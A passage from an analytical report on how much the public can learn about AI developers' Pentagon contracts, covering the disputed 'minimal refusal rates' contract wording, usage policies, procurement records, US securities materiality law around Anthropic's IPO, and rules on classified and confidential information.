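The most disputed documents concern models' refusals of user requests. Commercial models refuse some requests for safety reasons, which may hinder military users. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract version numbered P00003 required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI said that this was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract did not contain it.

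The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about P00003, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed this was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. The lawyer said days later that P00003 was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point.

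The papers show that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, but not that OpenAI agreed. A separate document shows that both sides accepted an expanded version of P00003 on 6 February, which could be the disputed text or a corrected one. The Pentagon's denial covers only "active" contracts, so an earlier, superseded version may have contained the phrase. OpenAI went further and said it had never agreed to such wording. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

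The signed page would probably settle the argument, but by early December 2026 neither the corrected P00003 nor Google's and xAI's classified-network agreements appeared to have been released. Freedom-of-information requests can reveal terms that a company did not disclose. In this case, though, the documents came out more than a year after the first agreements, and the public still cannot be sure which version is real.

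### What usage policies reveal

A usage policy is the only disclosure about military work that most developers keep permanently on their websites. It covers part of the fifth fact, the limits on use, but only roughly, because a developer can agree to different terms with a particular customer, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

Policies also change. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until the company removed the ban in 2024. When OpenAI took on its first large Pentagon agreement in June 2025, it said that every use must comply with its policies, which still prohibited developing weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By February 2026 it had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and was criticising other developers for relying mainly on usage policies as a safeguard. The public could no longer tell whether the 2025 assurance still applied.

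In 2025, Google dropped its weapons pledge and, as The Intercept notes, also withdrew a commitment not to use its AI for surveillance. The weapons pledge had covered technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others do so. That narrow wording allowed a good deal of military work, but it gave employees and journalists something specific to hold the company to.

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and gave feedback on its military policies. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she calls companies' public descriptions of permitted uses "vague by design" and argues that the vagueness keeps their leaders' options open. Her main example is the drone-swarm entry in which OpenAI's model would relay commanders' spoken orders. An OpenAI spokesperson said this use would have to comply with the usage policy,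 but the policy could allow or forbid it, depending on whether software that passes on orders counts as part of a weapon.

Shoker took part in discussions of these policies, so her view of the motive deserves more weight than an outsider's. But she relies only on public reporting and cites no internal document that shows intent. The vague wording could also have a more innocent explanation, because a company that writes one policy for millions of customers cannot foresee every use, and a very precise rule would soon be out of date. That would excuse vagueness in the policy, but not OpenAI's failure to say how the policy applied to a use it already knew about.

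Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" may soon make these policies much less important for work with the Pentagon. LexBlog reported that the department had not yet published the wording of the new clause.

### What procurement records show

The US government publishes purchasing records whether or not companies disclose their contracts. The Pentagon announces its larger awards, and federal databases list the money committed to each supplier.

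A government announcement can reveal details that a company's own account leaves out. In June 2025 the Department of War said OpenAI's prototype agreement was worth $200 million and would cover "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's post about the agreement mentioned cyber defence and helping service members get health care but, as SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out, did not use the word "warfighting".

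The databases are better on money, though they can be confusing. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal records, lists the potential value of the same agreement as $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the announced $200 million, which was a ceiling. The Pentagon also disclosed in its notice that it was committing only $1,999,998 at the start, and a later amendment added one dollar. The database figure gives no idea how large the work might become, but anyone who relied on the news would greatly overestimate what OpenAI had received by spring 2026.

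Records occasionally reveal an unannounced contract. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations, signed a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI. The HigherGov listing describes it only as "AI platform training". Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* found almost no public discussion of the agreement months later, though OpenAI had received more money from it than from the better-known $200 million deal.

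The Cyber Command agreement was still in effect on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI said publicly that the NSA would not use its services. Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, so the statement may have been accurate. But the two organisations work closely together, and Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both. Readers who knew about the agreement would probably have asked how OpenAI kept its work with Cyber Command separate from the NSA.

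Military contract data is also published with a 90-day delay, according to the Federal Procurement Data System's *DoD Data Availability* notice. An agreement signed on 27 February would therefore not have appeared until late May, when the argument over it had largely passed.

### What the records miss

The 2025 agreements were "other transaction agreements", which fall outside ordinary federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon favours them for prototypes because they are flexible and attract companies that have not worked with it before. Poulson reports that USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site, leaves them out. Until recently, anyone could find them in an older database, the Federal Procurement Data System. In late February 2026, the government began redirecting visitors from that database to another site, which requires an account to see the records. It had also briefly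 cut off anonymous access in January 2025, according to Poulson (2025), in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access*.

The government also has trouble keeping track of these agreements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the Pentagon does not track information it would need to judge whether the agreements are working. In an earlier review, GAO found that agencies used different methods to report billions of dollars of such spending. A law that only required the government to publish its existing records would therefore give the public records with the same gaps.

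Sales through other companies are even harder to trace. R&D World reported that Claude reached secure government systems through Amazon as well as Palantir. Sales of the models replacing Claude may now be hard to trace for the same reason. In September 2026, Michael told reporters that military users of Palantir's Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If Palantir pays for those models, its payments will not appear in the government's records of payments to OpenAI and xAI. The listing for OpenAI's own prototype agreement contains no subcontracts.

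Agencies may also buy AI without asking for it. GAO (2026) found that suppliers had introduced AI features to agencies that had not required AI. A database search for "artificial intelligence" could miss such a purchase because the original contract might describe only ordinary software.

Even the subcontracts that do appear may be false. Poulson reports that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, inserted two fake $1 subcontracts with OpenAI into official databases. Lovelace told a government inspector general about the flaw in mid-2025, but the entries were still there the following spring. A journalist who found them might have reported work that never happened, and a malicious person could have entered any amount.

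Agencies can also keep an award out of the databases on national security grounds, and some have done so for unclassified contracts. The Pentagon let the Defense Intelligence Agency and two other defence intelligence bodies withhold their unclassified contracts for 2007 and 2008, according to FAS's *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*, because the agencies feared that a searchable list would expose their missions and budgets. The concern is reasonable, since harmless entries can together reveal a pattern, but the waiver hid the existence of every contract, including any for cleaning or office furniture.

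A records request does not always produce the missing information. When reporters requested records about a generative AI test for which the Air Force had paid more than $100,000, the response included whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*.

The government can also delete published records. Poulson, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, found that it had deleted the entries for about $200 million of AI surveillance work. The largest contract, worth $142 million, was with a staffing company, ECS Federal, for analysing drone and satellite surveillance under Project Maven. Ten days after Poulson asked why, a defence official cited two exemptions in the purchasing rules, one for national security and classified information and the other for agencies to which the rules do not apply. The Pentagon would not say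 which exemption justified the deletion. Poulson had written about the contracts three years earlier, and the group Tech Inquiry still keeps copies of the records online.

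## When a defence contract is material to investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public owe investors information regardless of how well the Pentagon keeps its own records. The test under securities law is whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding how to invest or vote. There is no general rule about military contracts. This became a practical question for AI developers in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns xAI, and then Anthropic went public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

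### How the courts define "material"

The definition of "material" comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a takeover. National Industries had bought about a third of TSC's voting shares and put its nominees on the board. When TSC asked its shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National, one of them, Northway, complained that the voting papers left out facts about how much control National already had. A lower court had held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important or, in its other wording, that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix"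 of available information.

The "total mix" includes what investors already know from other sources. The Pentagon announced its July 2025 agreements and their $200 million ceilings, so a developer that repeated those facts in a filing would have added little. Disclosing a secret contract of the same size would add more.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) addressed when an event that may never happen is material to investors. Basic denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, although it was. After it announced the merger, shareholders who had already sold their shares sued. The company argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that materiality depends on balancing the probability of an event against its likely magnitude, judged against the company's activity as a whole. A merger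 can therefore be material while it is still unlikely, because it would matter so much to the shareholders of a small firm. Lawyers often shorten the test to probability times magnitude, though the Court named no figure above which the product becomes material.

Many companies and auditors would like a numerical threshold for materiality, and some used to treat any accounting error below 5% as harmless. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, accepted 5% as a first step but wrote that relying on any percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They said a small error can be material if, for example, it hides an unlawful transaction, turns a loss into a profit, or concerns a part of the business that managers have called important to future profits. If a developer told investors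 that government work would drive its growth, an error in its government revenue would matter more than its size suggested.

The bulletin also tells companies to consider small errors both individually and together, which could matter to a developer with dozens of minor defence contracts. But it is staff guidance, without the force of an SEC rule, and it concerns mistakes in financial statements, so it doesn't require a company to describe a contract whose revenue it has counted correctly.

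A closer parallel to the Anthropic dispute comes from *Auditing Standard No. 14* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. Under that standard, an illegal payment too small to matter in itself could be material if there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a material loss of revenue. Most defence contracts are legal, but a small one can likewise have large consequences.

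### When a company may stay silent

A fact can be material without the company having to announce it. The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements about material facts and forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the rule's ban on misleading omissions.

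Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. Its filings did not discuss an international rule that was about to restrict ships from burning such oil. In 2018 the company reported that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss known trends, so its silence about this one was fraud. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that pure silence does not break Rule 10b-5, even when another rule required the company to speak, but that a half-truth can. The justices compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

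Suppose a listed developer secretly supplies software for choosing targets. If it never discusses its military customers, its investors probably have no claim under Rule 10b-5. But if it tells them that it supplies the armed forces with translation and office tools, the statement is true but misleading. Investors could sue, though they would have to show that the omission was material, that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Saying "no comment" is safer for the company than giving a partial answer, and in *Basic* the Court treated "no comment" as equivalent to silence.

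Rule 10b-5 gives developers an awkward incentive to say little about their defence contracts. A company that partly explains its Pentagon contract, as OpenAI did, takes a greater legal risk than one that says as little as xAI, because it has made more statements that an omission could make misleading.

A company takes a greater legal risk by leaving information out of a prospectus, the document it publishes before first selling shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, omits a material fact that the rules require. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. *Macquarie* did not change liability under Section 11, and the SEC can still take action against a listed company that omits required information from its regular reports.

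Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, unless it meets the conditions for a delay. A listed European developer that won or lost a price-moving defence contract would therefore have to disclose this by default, whereas an American one would usually have to do so only if a specific rule required it.

### Filing rules that could reach defence work

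Several SEC and accounting rules could each lead an AI developer to disclose something about its military customers, though none was written with AI in mind.

| Subject | What triggers disclosure | What investors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Description of business | The information is material to understanding the business | How far the company depends on government work, including contracts that the government can end at will |
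| Major customers | One customer provides at least 10% of revenue; all federal agencies count as one | The amount of revenue, though not necessarily the customer's name |
| Legal proceedings | A material case outside routine litigation, including one the company knows a government is planning | The court, the parties and the claims |
| Risk factors | A material reason why the shares are risky | What could go wrong with a contract or a relationship |
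| Known trends | An uncertainty is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or profit | The expected effect of winning or losing government business |
| Material contracts | A material contract is out of the ordinary for the company, or the business substantially depends on it | The contract itself, possibly with redactions |

Only the last rule could make the actual limits on military use public. But selling access to models is an AI developer's ordinary business, so the rule would usually not cover a Pentagon contract unless the company depended on it. Even then, the company could black out immaterial terms that it normally kept private. This protects commercially confidential information, and separate SEC rules cover classified information.

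Disclosures about legal proceedings may be the most revealing. A developer that sues the government has to describe the case in its securities filings, and investors can then read the court file, which will usually contain far more information. However, most developers will never go to court over a Pentagon contract.

Once a company is listed, it must file annual and quarterly reports. It must also report within four business days when it signs or ends a material contract outside its ordinary business. If a break like the one in February 2026 happened now, Anthropic's lawyers would have to decide quickly whether the lost contract met that description.

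### What binds a private company

Before it goes public, a developer has to publish almost nothing about its defence contracts. It can raise billions of dollars from wealthy investors and institutions under exemptions that require little more than a short notice to the SEC. Large investors negotiate for the information they want and usually agree to keep it secret. A company that pays its staff more than $10 million a year in shares must give them financial statements and a description of the risks, but it may require them to keep these documents confidential.

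The rules against fraud apply to private companies too. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with, among other things, telling investors that the US military had used its machines on the battlefield in Afghanistan. The military had never done so. A private AI company that wanted to impress investors might be tempted to exaggerate its defence work in the same way. A company that preferred to hide such work could lawfully say nothing about it to the public.

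A private company must begin public reporting once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 registered shareholders or 500 who don't qualify as sophisticated investors. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count towards either shareholder threshold. A developer can therefore become very large before outsiders have a right to read its accounts.

A company that goes public doesn't have to disclose its finances to investors at once either. Carter (2026) reported in *Anthropic files IPO to take company public* that Anthropic filed preliminary papers in June 2026, which let regulators review its finances privately. The public version followed on 26 October. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), which left ordinary investors about three weeks to study some 300 pages. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts come under the same filing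 rules only once that company files publicly, and outsiders could not see a confidential draft.

### A small contract and a large dispute

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The company's first public filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in another $17 billion between July and September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), for a total of $33.3 billion in nine months.

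Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within those nine months, the contract would have produced 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the period. Spread evenly over two years, the contract comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These figures probably overstate the contract's share of revenue, since $200 million was a ceiling.

The same agreement was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when it was new. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was $1.4 billion, so $25 million would have been 1.8% of it. A year later, the contract's terms and military purpose had not changed, but its share of revenue had fallen by more than 90%. A test based on company size will let a fast-growing developer stop mentioning a contract it once had to consider disclosing.

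The dispute over the contract could cost far more. Taken literally, Hegseth's first announcement of the designation would have stopped Amazon and Google from doing business with Anthropic. Both companies sell Anthropic's models and supply it with computing power. The formal letter later narrowed the designation.

The table applies the *Basic* formula to three possible outcomes. It assumes yearly revenue of $68 billion, which is four times third-quarter revenue. The first row uses half the contract's ceiling, and the probabilities and losses in the other rows are hypothetical.

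| Outcome | Probability | Yearly revenue lost | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon ends its own contract | 100% | $0.1 billion (0.15%) | $0.1 billion |
| Contractors stop using Claude in Pentagon work | 50% (hypothetical) | $1.4 billion (2%, hypothetical) | $0.7 billion |
| Every military contractor drops Claude completely | 10% (hypothetical) | $20.4 billion (30%, hypothetical) | $2.0 billion |

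On these assumptions, the least likely outcome has the largest expected cost, about twenty times that of losing the contract. Even at a probability of 1%, a complete boycott would have an expected cost above the contract's full $200 million value.

The expected cost of the boycott is still only 3% of revenue, below the old 5% rule of thumb. But few investors would treat a one-in-ten chance of losing 30% of sales the same as a certain loss of 3%. A 30% fall in sales could leave a company unable to pay for computing power it had already ordered. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. This is why the *Basic* test weighs the size of an event as well as its probability, and why a lawyer would probably advise disclosure in the third case but not in the first.

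The answer also changes with the date, because a company has to judge materiality on what it knows at the time. The boycott looked most likely in the five days or so between Hegseth's announcement and the arrival of the formal letter. The August ruling in California reduced the risk again, and the D.C. Circuit's decision in September restored some of it. Anthropic's lawyers might therefore reasonably have reached different answers in March, August and October.

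Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The lowest figure consistent with that claim, $2 billion, would equal 6% of its revenue for the first nine months. The estimate calls for some caution, because a company asking a judge to block a government measure has to show serious harm and so has an incentive to emphasise it.

Anthropic's later revenue looks less alarming. It grew by about 144% in the second quarter, just after the designation, and by about 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slower third quarter mainly to models that users disliked and to stronger competition. The designation clearly did not stop the company growing, but it may still have been expensive, since nobody can count the customers who quietly chose another supplier.

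Anthropic lost its best-known government customer, the Department of War. By mid-June the department was reporting that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and by October it had stopped using them altogether. Anthropic still went on to hold the largest share sale on record, which is fairly strong evidence that the contract was immaterial to its finances.

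The distinction between silence and half-truth matters here too. On 5 March Amodei said publicly that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of customers. That statement and Anthropic's warning to the court about billions in lost revenue can both be true, since customers may leave out of nervousness even when the law lets them stay, and a few large customers may account for much of the revenue. But a company that gave investors only the reassuring statement while privately expecting to lose billions would risk telling the sort of half-truth that *Macquarie* left open to lawsuits. Anthropic's court papers made its warning about lost revenue public.

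### How three companies' filings treat government work

Anthropic's prospectus follows the pattern of the worked example by warning investors about the conflict. Reuters saw a copy before publication, and Business Standard ran its report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic told investors about Trump's order and the Pentagon's designation, and said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result. It also described the June export restrictions, which had led it to disable two models for all customers, and warned that the government might take similar action again.

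According to Nolan, Anthropic added that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that the dispute could harm its reputation however the lawsuits ended. A dispute over a tiny contract could therefore hurt the rest of the business. These warnings are more specific than the usual one that relations with a government might worsen.

Still, the warning Reuters quoted doesn't quantify the losses, and "may" in a risk factor can mislead investors if the harm has already happened. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Facebook could have misled investors by describing the misuse of user data as only a possibility after it had happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. By October 2026 Anthropic had had seven months to see which customers left. If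 it already knew of material losses, investors were entitled to a more definite statement.

Investors may also overlook such a warning. Risk factors take up about 94 pages of the prospectus, and Mowshowitz calls documents of this kind mostly "repetitious boilerplate", though he adds that some parts do matter. A company can protect itself by listing every conceivable danger, which makes the important ones harder to find, a problem the Supreme Court worried about in *TSC*. Readers can't rely on the SEC to check the document either, since the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy or adequacy.

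Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added the third-quarter results. These more than doubled the revenue against which an investor would measure the Pentagon agreement, so the agreement looked even smaller.

SpaceX is much more dependent on governments. Its May 2026 prospectus, which included xAI, attributed about a fifth of revenue to government customers. If the US government alone accounts for at least half of that, it meets the 10% threshold for a major customer. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) compares the two companies' warnings and notes that SpaceX also stressed its relationships with government.

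Yet investors can learn very little about military AI from the larger figure. SpaceX launches rockets for NASA, a civilian agency, as well as for the armed forces, and it sells satellite communications. An investor who knows that government provides a fifth of its revenue can't work out how much of that pays for Grok, xAI's model, on classified networks. If xAI had issued its own prospectus when it was a separate company, it would have had to weigh the Pentagon agreement against its own much smaller revenue. Now that xAI is part of SpaceX, an agreement has to be far larger to be material.

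Palantir shows what investors can see when government work is a main line of business. It reports results in two segments, commercial and government. According to its annual report for 2024, the government segment brought in about $1.57 billion of the company's $2.87 billion in revenue, or 55%. Investors can follow the segment's growth and profits every quarter, and Palantir has to discuss anything that would materially affect the segment, such as a change in military budgets.

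But the government segment includes health agencies and foreign states, so even Palantir's figures don't measure "military revenue". They show that sales to governments rose, but omit most of what the company's critics want to know, including which operations the software supported and what limits the contracts contained. The figures also don't show how much of the money went to the AI developers whose models Palantir builds into its products.

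### What an investor's test leaves out

Developers could argue that these rules are enough. The materiality test is flexible enough to cover new technology, and courts have had fifty years to refine it. Investors who lose money have a strong motive to enforce it. The test also filters out the payroll contracts that would clutter a public register. And if customers, staff or governments care enough about a military contract to act, the resulting losses may make it material, as happened with Anthropic's dispute.

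The materiality test measures only importance to investors, who may have little at stake in a contract that matters greatly to someone else. Google's cloud chief reportedly told staff in 2018 that the company's Project Maven contract was worth only $9 million. That was less than 0.01% of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which was $110.9 billion. Few analysts would have changed their valuation of the company because of the contract, but several thousand employees thought the work important enough to sign a protest.

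Project Nimbus is bigger but still tiny by this measure. If Google had received the full $1.2 billion in one year, with none going to Amazon, it would have been about a third of 1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. A Palestinian whose calls or photographs end up in a military database has just as much at stake, however small the contract is relative to the supplier's revenue.

If its revenue continued at the third-quarter pace, Anthropic could earn nearly $6.8 billion a year from the federal government before the 10% rule for major customers required disclosure. That is about half of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all autonomous systems in 2026. Alphabet could earn almost $35 billion, more than twice that request. Other rules might require disclosure sooner, but they depend on the company's judgment of what is material, and outsiders can't easily challenge that judgment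 when they don't know the contract exists.

Secrecy can also weaken the duty to disclose. Under the *Basic* formula, the risk from a controversial contract is the probability of a backlash multiplied by the harm it would do to the company. A company that hides the contract well makes a backlash less likely, and can then more easily call the contract immaterial. For example, Google's work on Maven was a minor risk to the company until journalists revealed it.

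Investors' lawyers can argue that materiality depends on how a reasonable investor would react to learning a fact, and that if disclosure would lower the share price, this suggests the fact was important all along. The SEC's staff accept in their accounting bulletin that companies should take an expected market reaction into account, but they call market reaction alone "too blunt an instrument to be depended on". A company would also have to predict how the public would respond to work the public has never heard of, and its managers have an obvious interest in predicting a mild response.

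Even when a contract is material, the company may not have to disclose how the military uses its system. Of the six facts about a contract, securities law is most likely to reveal its existence and value. It may also reveal the customer. It will reveal the purpose and the limits on use only if they affect the company's prospects. It is least likely to reveal actual use, because an investor can judge the risk of losing a contract without knowing whether the model helped to choose targets.

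Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which complicates this a little. It told investors on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. A secret contract that contradicted the mission would arguably be material to people who had bought shares partly because of that mission. But courts often dismiss broad statements about values as "puffery", too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Investors would have much firmer grounds to sue if the contract broke a specific promise, such as a refusal to support mass surveillance of Americans.

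Congress or the SEC could widen the test to include ethical as well as financial importance. But when environmental campaigners pressed the SEC in the 1970s to require much more disclosure about companies' social conduct, it largely refused, reasoning that its job was to protect investors. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1979.

The EU has gone further with what it calls double materiality. Large companies covered by its sustainability reporting rules must consider both how the world affects their finances and how they affect people and the environment. They assess harm to people by how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. By that test, a $9 million contract could be more material than a $9 billion one. The EU has since reduced the number of companies that must report, partly because of the cost, and companies still make the first judgment about their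 own effects. But the rules still require those companies to consider the people affected by a contract, whom an American prospectus has to mention only when the effects on them threaten the share price.

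## What secrecy protects, and how company filings deal with it

The EU's rules on reporting harm to people let a company leave out classified information, even when it is material. US securities law is stricter and forbids companies to include classified information in their filings. But much of what AI developers don't disclose about their military work is not classified. Sometimes the contract bars them from disclosing it, and sometimes they want to keep it from competitors. A developer that says it "can't discuss" a contract may have any of these three reasons, and the law treats them very differently.

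### Who may classify information

Only the government can classify information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, the power belongs to the president, the vice-president, and agency heads and other officials who receive it from the president or by delegation. They may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, including work contractors do for it. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as military plans, weapons systems or intelligence activities.

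The order then sets a test of harm, which Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reproduces. The official must decide that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if its release would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

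A developer therefore can't classify its own contract. Its cleared staff can only copy existing markings onto new documents. For example, an engineer who uses a Secret document to write a report marks the report Secret too. Most classified documents get their markings this way, without anyone reassessing the harm that disclosure would cause.

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment, and they are supposed to leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need. Outsiders can do little to enforce the second rule, because under the order it creates no rights that a court can review. A leak doesn't declassify information, so a developer may be unable to correct a newspaper's mistaken report about a secret contract.

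An agreement can be partly classified. Google's contract for classified networks is secret, for example, but its existence is public. It is usually better to ask whether each of the six facts about a contract is classified, since the answers may differ.

### Contract clauses and business secrets

Many Pentagon contracts also restrict what a supplier can say about unclassified work. A long-standing clause in the department's purchasing rules bars the supplier from giving outsiders any unclassified information about the contract or a related programme unless the information is already public, comes from certain basic research, or has the contracting officer's written approval. The supplier must request approval at least ten business days before releasing the information. The officer can refuse without describing any damage to national security.

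The 2025 agreements with AI developers fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules, so this clause, or a similar one, would apply only if the parties included it. OpenAI published two paragraphs of its Pentagon contract a day after announcing the deal. Either the contract allowed this or the Pentagon agreed to it, so withholding the rest was at least partly a choice.

Commercially confidential information belongs to the company, which can publish it whenever it likes. For an AI developer, this information might include the price it charges per query or how its safety filters work.

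| | Classified information | Unclassified information under a secrecy clause | Commercially confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An authorised official | The customer | The company |
| Test | Damage to national security that the official can describe | Whatever the contract provides | Whether the company keeps it private |
| Can the developer publish it? | No | With the customer's consent | Yes |
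| Treatment in SEC filings | The company must leave it out | No special exemption | The company can ask to keep it from the public |
| Freedom-of-information exemption | Exemption 1 | None of its own | Exemption 4 |

The Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies, not companies, so anyone using it to seek OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon must ask the Pentagon. If an agency refuses a request, it has the burden of justifying the refusal in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* explains. The act has nine exemptions that an agency can cite. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and agencies have found it easier to use since 2019, when the Supreme Court dropped a requirement to show that release would cause substantial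 competitive harm.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, if that law meets certain conditions, according to the Justice Department's *Exemption 3*. Several such laws are relevant to AI contracts. One, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, exempts some of the NSA's operational files from ordinary searches. Another lets the Pentagon withhold for five years the proposals, business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence when seeking the kind of agreement it signed with AI developers in 2025. That law covers what a developer submitted, so it should not by itself keep the signed terms secret.

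An agency can also refuse to say whether a record exists. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had built in the 1970s to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes was mining the seabed. The most sensitive of the six facts about that contract was the first, that it existed.

A secrecy clause does not by itself fit any of the nine exemptions. If a contract term is unclassified, has no commercial value and falls under no other secrecy law, the Pentagon should have to release it on request, even though the clause stops the developer from mentioning it.

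### How a company files around a secret

The SEC has two nearly identical rules on classified information, both dating from 1968. Rule 171, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, covers prospectuses and other papers used to sell shares. Rule 0-6, in a later part of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the reports and voting papers of companies that are already listed. Both override any other requirement to disclose, and work as follows:

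1. Before filing, the company sends the documents or information to the agency responsible.
2. The agency states in writing that the material is classified, or that it has yet to decide.
3. The company leaves the material out and files the agency's statement in its place.
4. If the agency clears some information on the same subject, the company can include it, and gives the SEC a written statement that the agency has done so.
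5. While the agency is deciding, the SEC can protect any of the material it already holds.

If a listed developer depended on one large Pentagon contract and only the contract's purpose was classified, it would have to omit the purpose, but the rules would not excuse omitting the value or the customer. The developer may rely on the agency's statement, so it doesn't have to judge whether the classification was justified.

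The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondisclosure of information filed with the Commission and with any exchange* lets a company object to the publication of business secrets it files with the SEC. The agency's staff still receive the information and can question whether investors need it. They cannot review classified information this way because it never enters the filing.

The agency that answers the company's questions will often be its customer. If Anthropic had been a listed company in March 2026 and had wanted to describe a classified part of its dispute with the Pentagon, it would have had to submit the passage to the Pentagon first. Neither rule gives the agency a deadline, although a listed company may have only four business days to report losing an important contract. The agency can't lawfully classify a fact merely because it is embarrassing, but the SEC's rules give the company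 and its shareholders no way to appeal its decision.

Neither rule permits a false or misleading statement, so a developer could decline to describe its classified work but could not tell investors that it had none.

### The accounting exemption

The *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* requires companies with listed shares to keep accurate books and maintain controls over their accounting. Congress passed it after many American companies admitted to bribing foreign officials, often from secret funds. The act also created a national security exemption from these duties, in section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act.

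The exemption protects someone who cooperates with an agency on a national security matter, if the agency head has ordered the act in a specific written directive and has presidential authority to do so. The directive must set out the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency renews it. Every October the agency head must send a summary of the directives to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence the job of authorising these directives.

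An intelligence agency might direct a company to record a payment under a cover name so that its bookkeepers would not learn who the customer was. An early draft, *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), explains that without an exemption, a company might break the law by hiding secret work from its own accountants. The draft's exemption would have applied only where accurate records were likely to reveal classified information, and the president would have had to review each directive. Congress dropped both conditions, which gave agencies more freedom in what they can order. It instead required them to report to its committees, so more people outside the executive branch learn of the orders.

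Section 13(b)(3) lifts the duties on books and controls, but it does not lift the duty to file reports or permit fraud against investors. Commentators sometimes overstate it as a power to excuse companies from securities law. Because the summaries are confidential, the public can't tell how often agencies use it or whether any AI developer has received a directive.

### How defence contractors report secret programmes

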